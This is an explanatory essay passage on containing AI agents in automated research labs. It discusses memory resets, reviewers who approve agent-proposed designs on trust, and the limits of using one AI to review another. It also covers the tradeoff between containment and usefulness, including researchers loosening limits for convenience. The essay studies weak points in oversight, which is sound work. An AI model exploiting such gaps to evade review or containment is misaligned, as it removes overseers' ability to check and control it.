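The secure reset that Babcock and colleagues require suggests a partial remedy. Between campaigns, the laboratory could erase the agent's notes and return only the data and conclusions that people had reviewed. This would make the agent more like Lampson's memoryless program, but it would also lose useful experience. LabEvolver's agents had far fewer actions blocked when they kept their memory, so an agent that starts afresh each time may make more of the ordinary mistakes that containment is supposed to prevent.

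Reviewing the notes is probably better than erasing them while they are short enough to read. It also gives overseers a reason to keep up with the work, which they would otherwise have little time to do.

### Judging a design may take as much skill as making it

If an agent proposes a catalyst that no chemist would have thought of, the chemists who review it may not understand why it works. They might then approve it on trust, which would make the review a formality.

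In many cases, though, checking is far easier than inventing. A reviewer can reject a bad bridge design without being able to draw a better one. Finding a good catalyst may take thousands of experiments, while confirming that it raises the yield takes a few. QuEra's engineers could test their laser-recovery script thoroughly without having invented it.

This objection is strongest for claims about performance, because one good test can show that a design does a particular thing. Showing that it does nothing harmful requires considering everything it might do. A chemist can wet a coating to see whether it repels water, but finding out whether it harms anyone over ten years of use requires waiting ten years or having a good theory of how it might.

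A second AI could help with the review. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that there are mathematical limits to using one AI to guarantee that another poses no risk. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible program, but a review can be useful without such a guarantee. Choosing the reviewer is difficult in practice, because a weaker model may miss what the stronger one did, while an equally strong model raises the same questions of trust as the agent it is reviewing.

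Laboratories can also make review easier by asking for designs that people can follow. They could require an agent to use ingredients whose hazards are already known where possible, and to explain each departure from an established procedure. Some good designs would fail that requirement and have to wait until someone understood them.

### Tighter limits cost usefulness

Babcock and colleagues sort containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, and includes measures such as an off switch within reach. Medium containment noticeably reduces performance or makes development harder. Heavy containment, such as allowing only multiple-choice answers, severely limits what the AI can do or how easily people can study it. In 2016, they thought that current research needed nothing beyond light containment and that developers were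 unlikely to adopt anything heavier. They expected light containment to be insufficient for an AI that had shown it could improve itself.

Limits on an agent can hinder its research, but some have little effect. A fairly tight injection budget hardly hurt the Toronto agent's performance in the replays. Exhaust filters cost money and need maintenance, but they do not restrict the agent's choice of experiments. A cap on the amount of reagent in each bottle may hardly affect a laboratory that works with drops. The limits that hinder research most are mostly those on information, such as withholding results from the agent or restricting the answers it can give, because they interfere with the learning that is the laboratory's purpose.

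Inconvenience also affects safety directly, because people remove limits that get in their way. The 2017 guidelines warn about a container that is usable only up to a point, after which a researcher breaks something important to get past a restriction. The Toronto researcher's change to the injection limit was a harmless example. Strict containment may protect less than looser containment if people regularly bypass it for convenience.

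Competition adds to the pressure to weaken containment. Babcock and colleagues considered the strictest proposals too burdensome for competitive AI projects to adopt, and a laboratory racing to publish or patent a discovery has similar reasons to loosen its limits. A funder or regulator could reduce that pressure by requiring the same minimum limits of every laboratory, so that careful laboratories would not be at a disadvantage.
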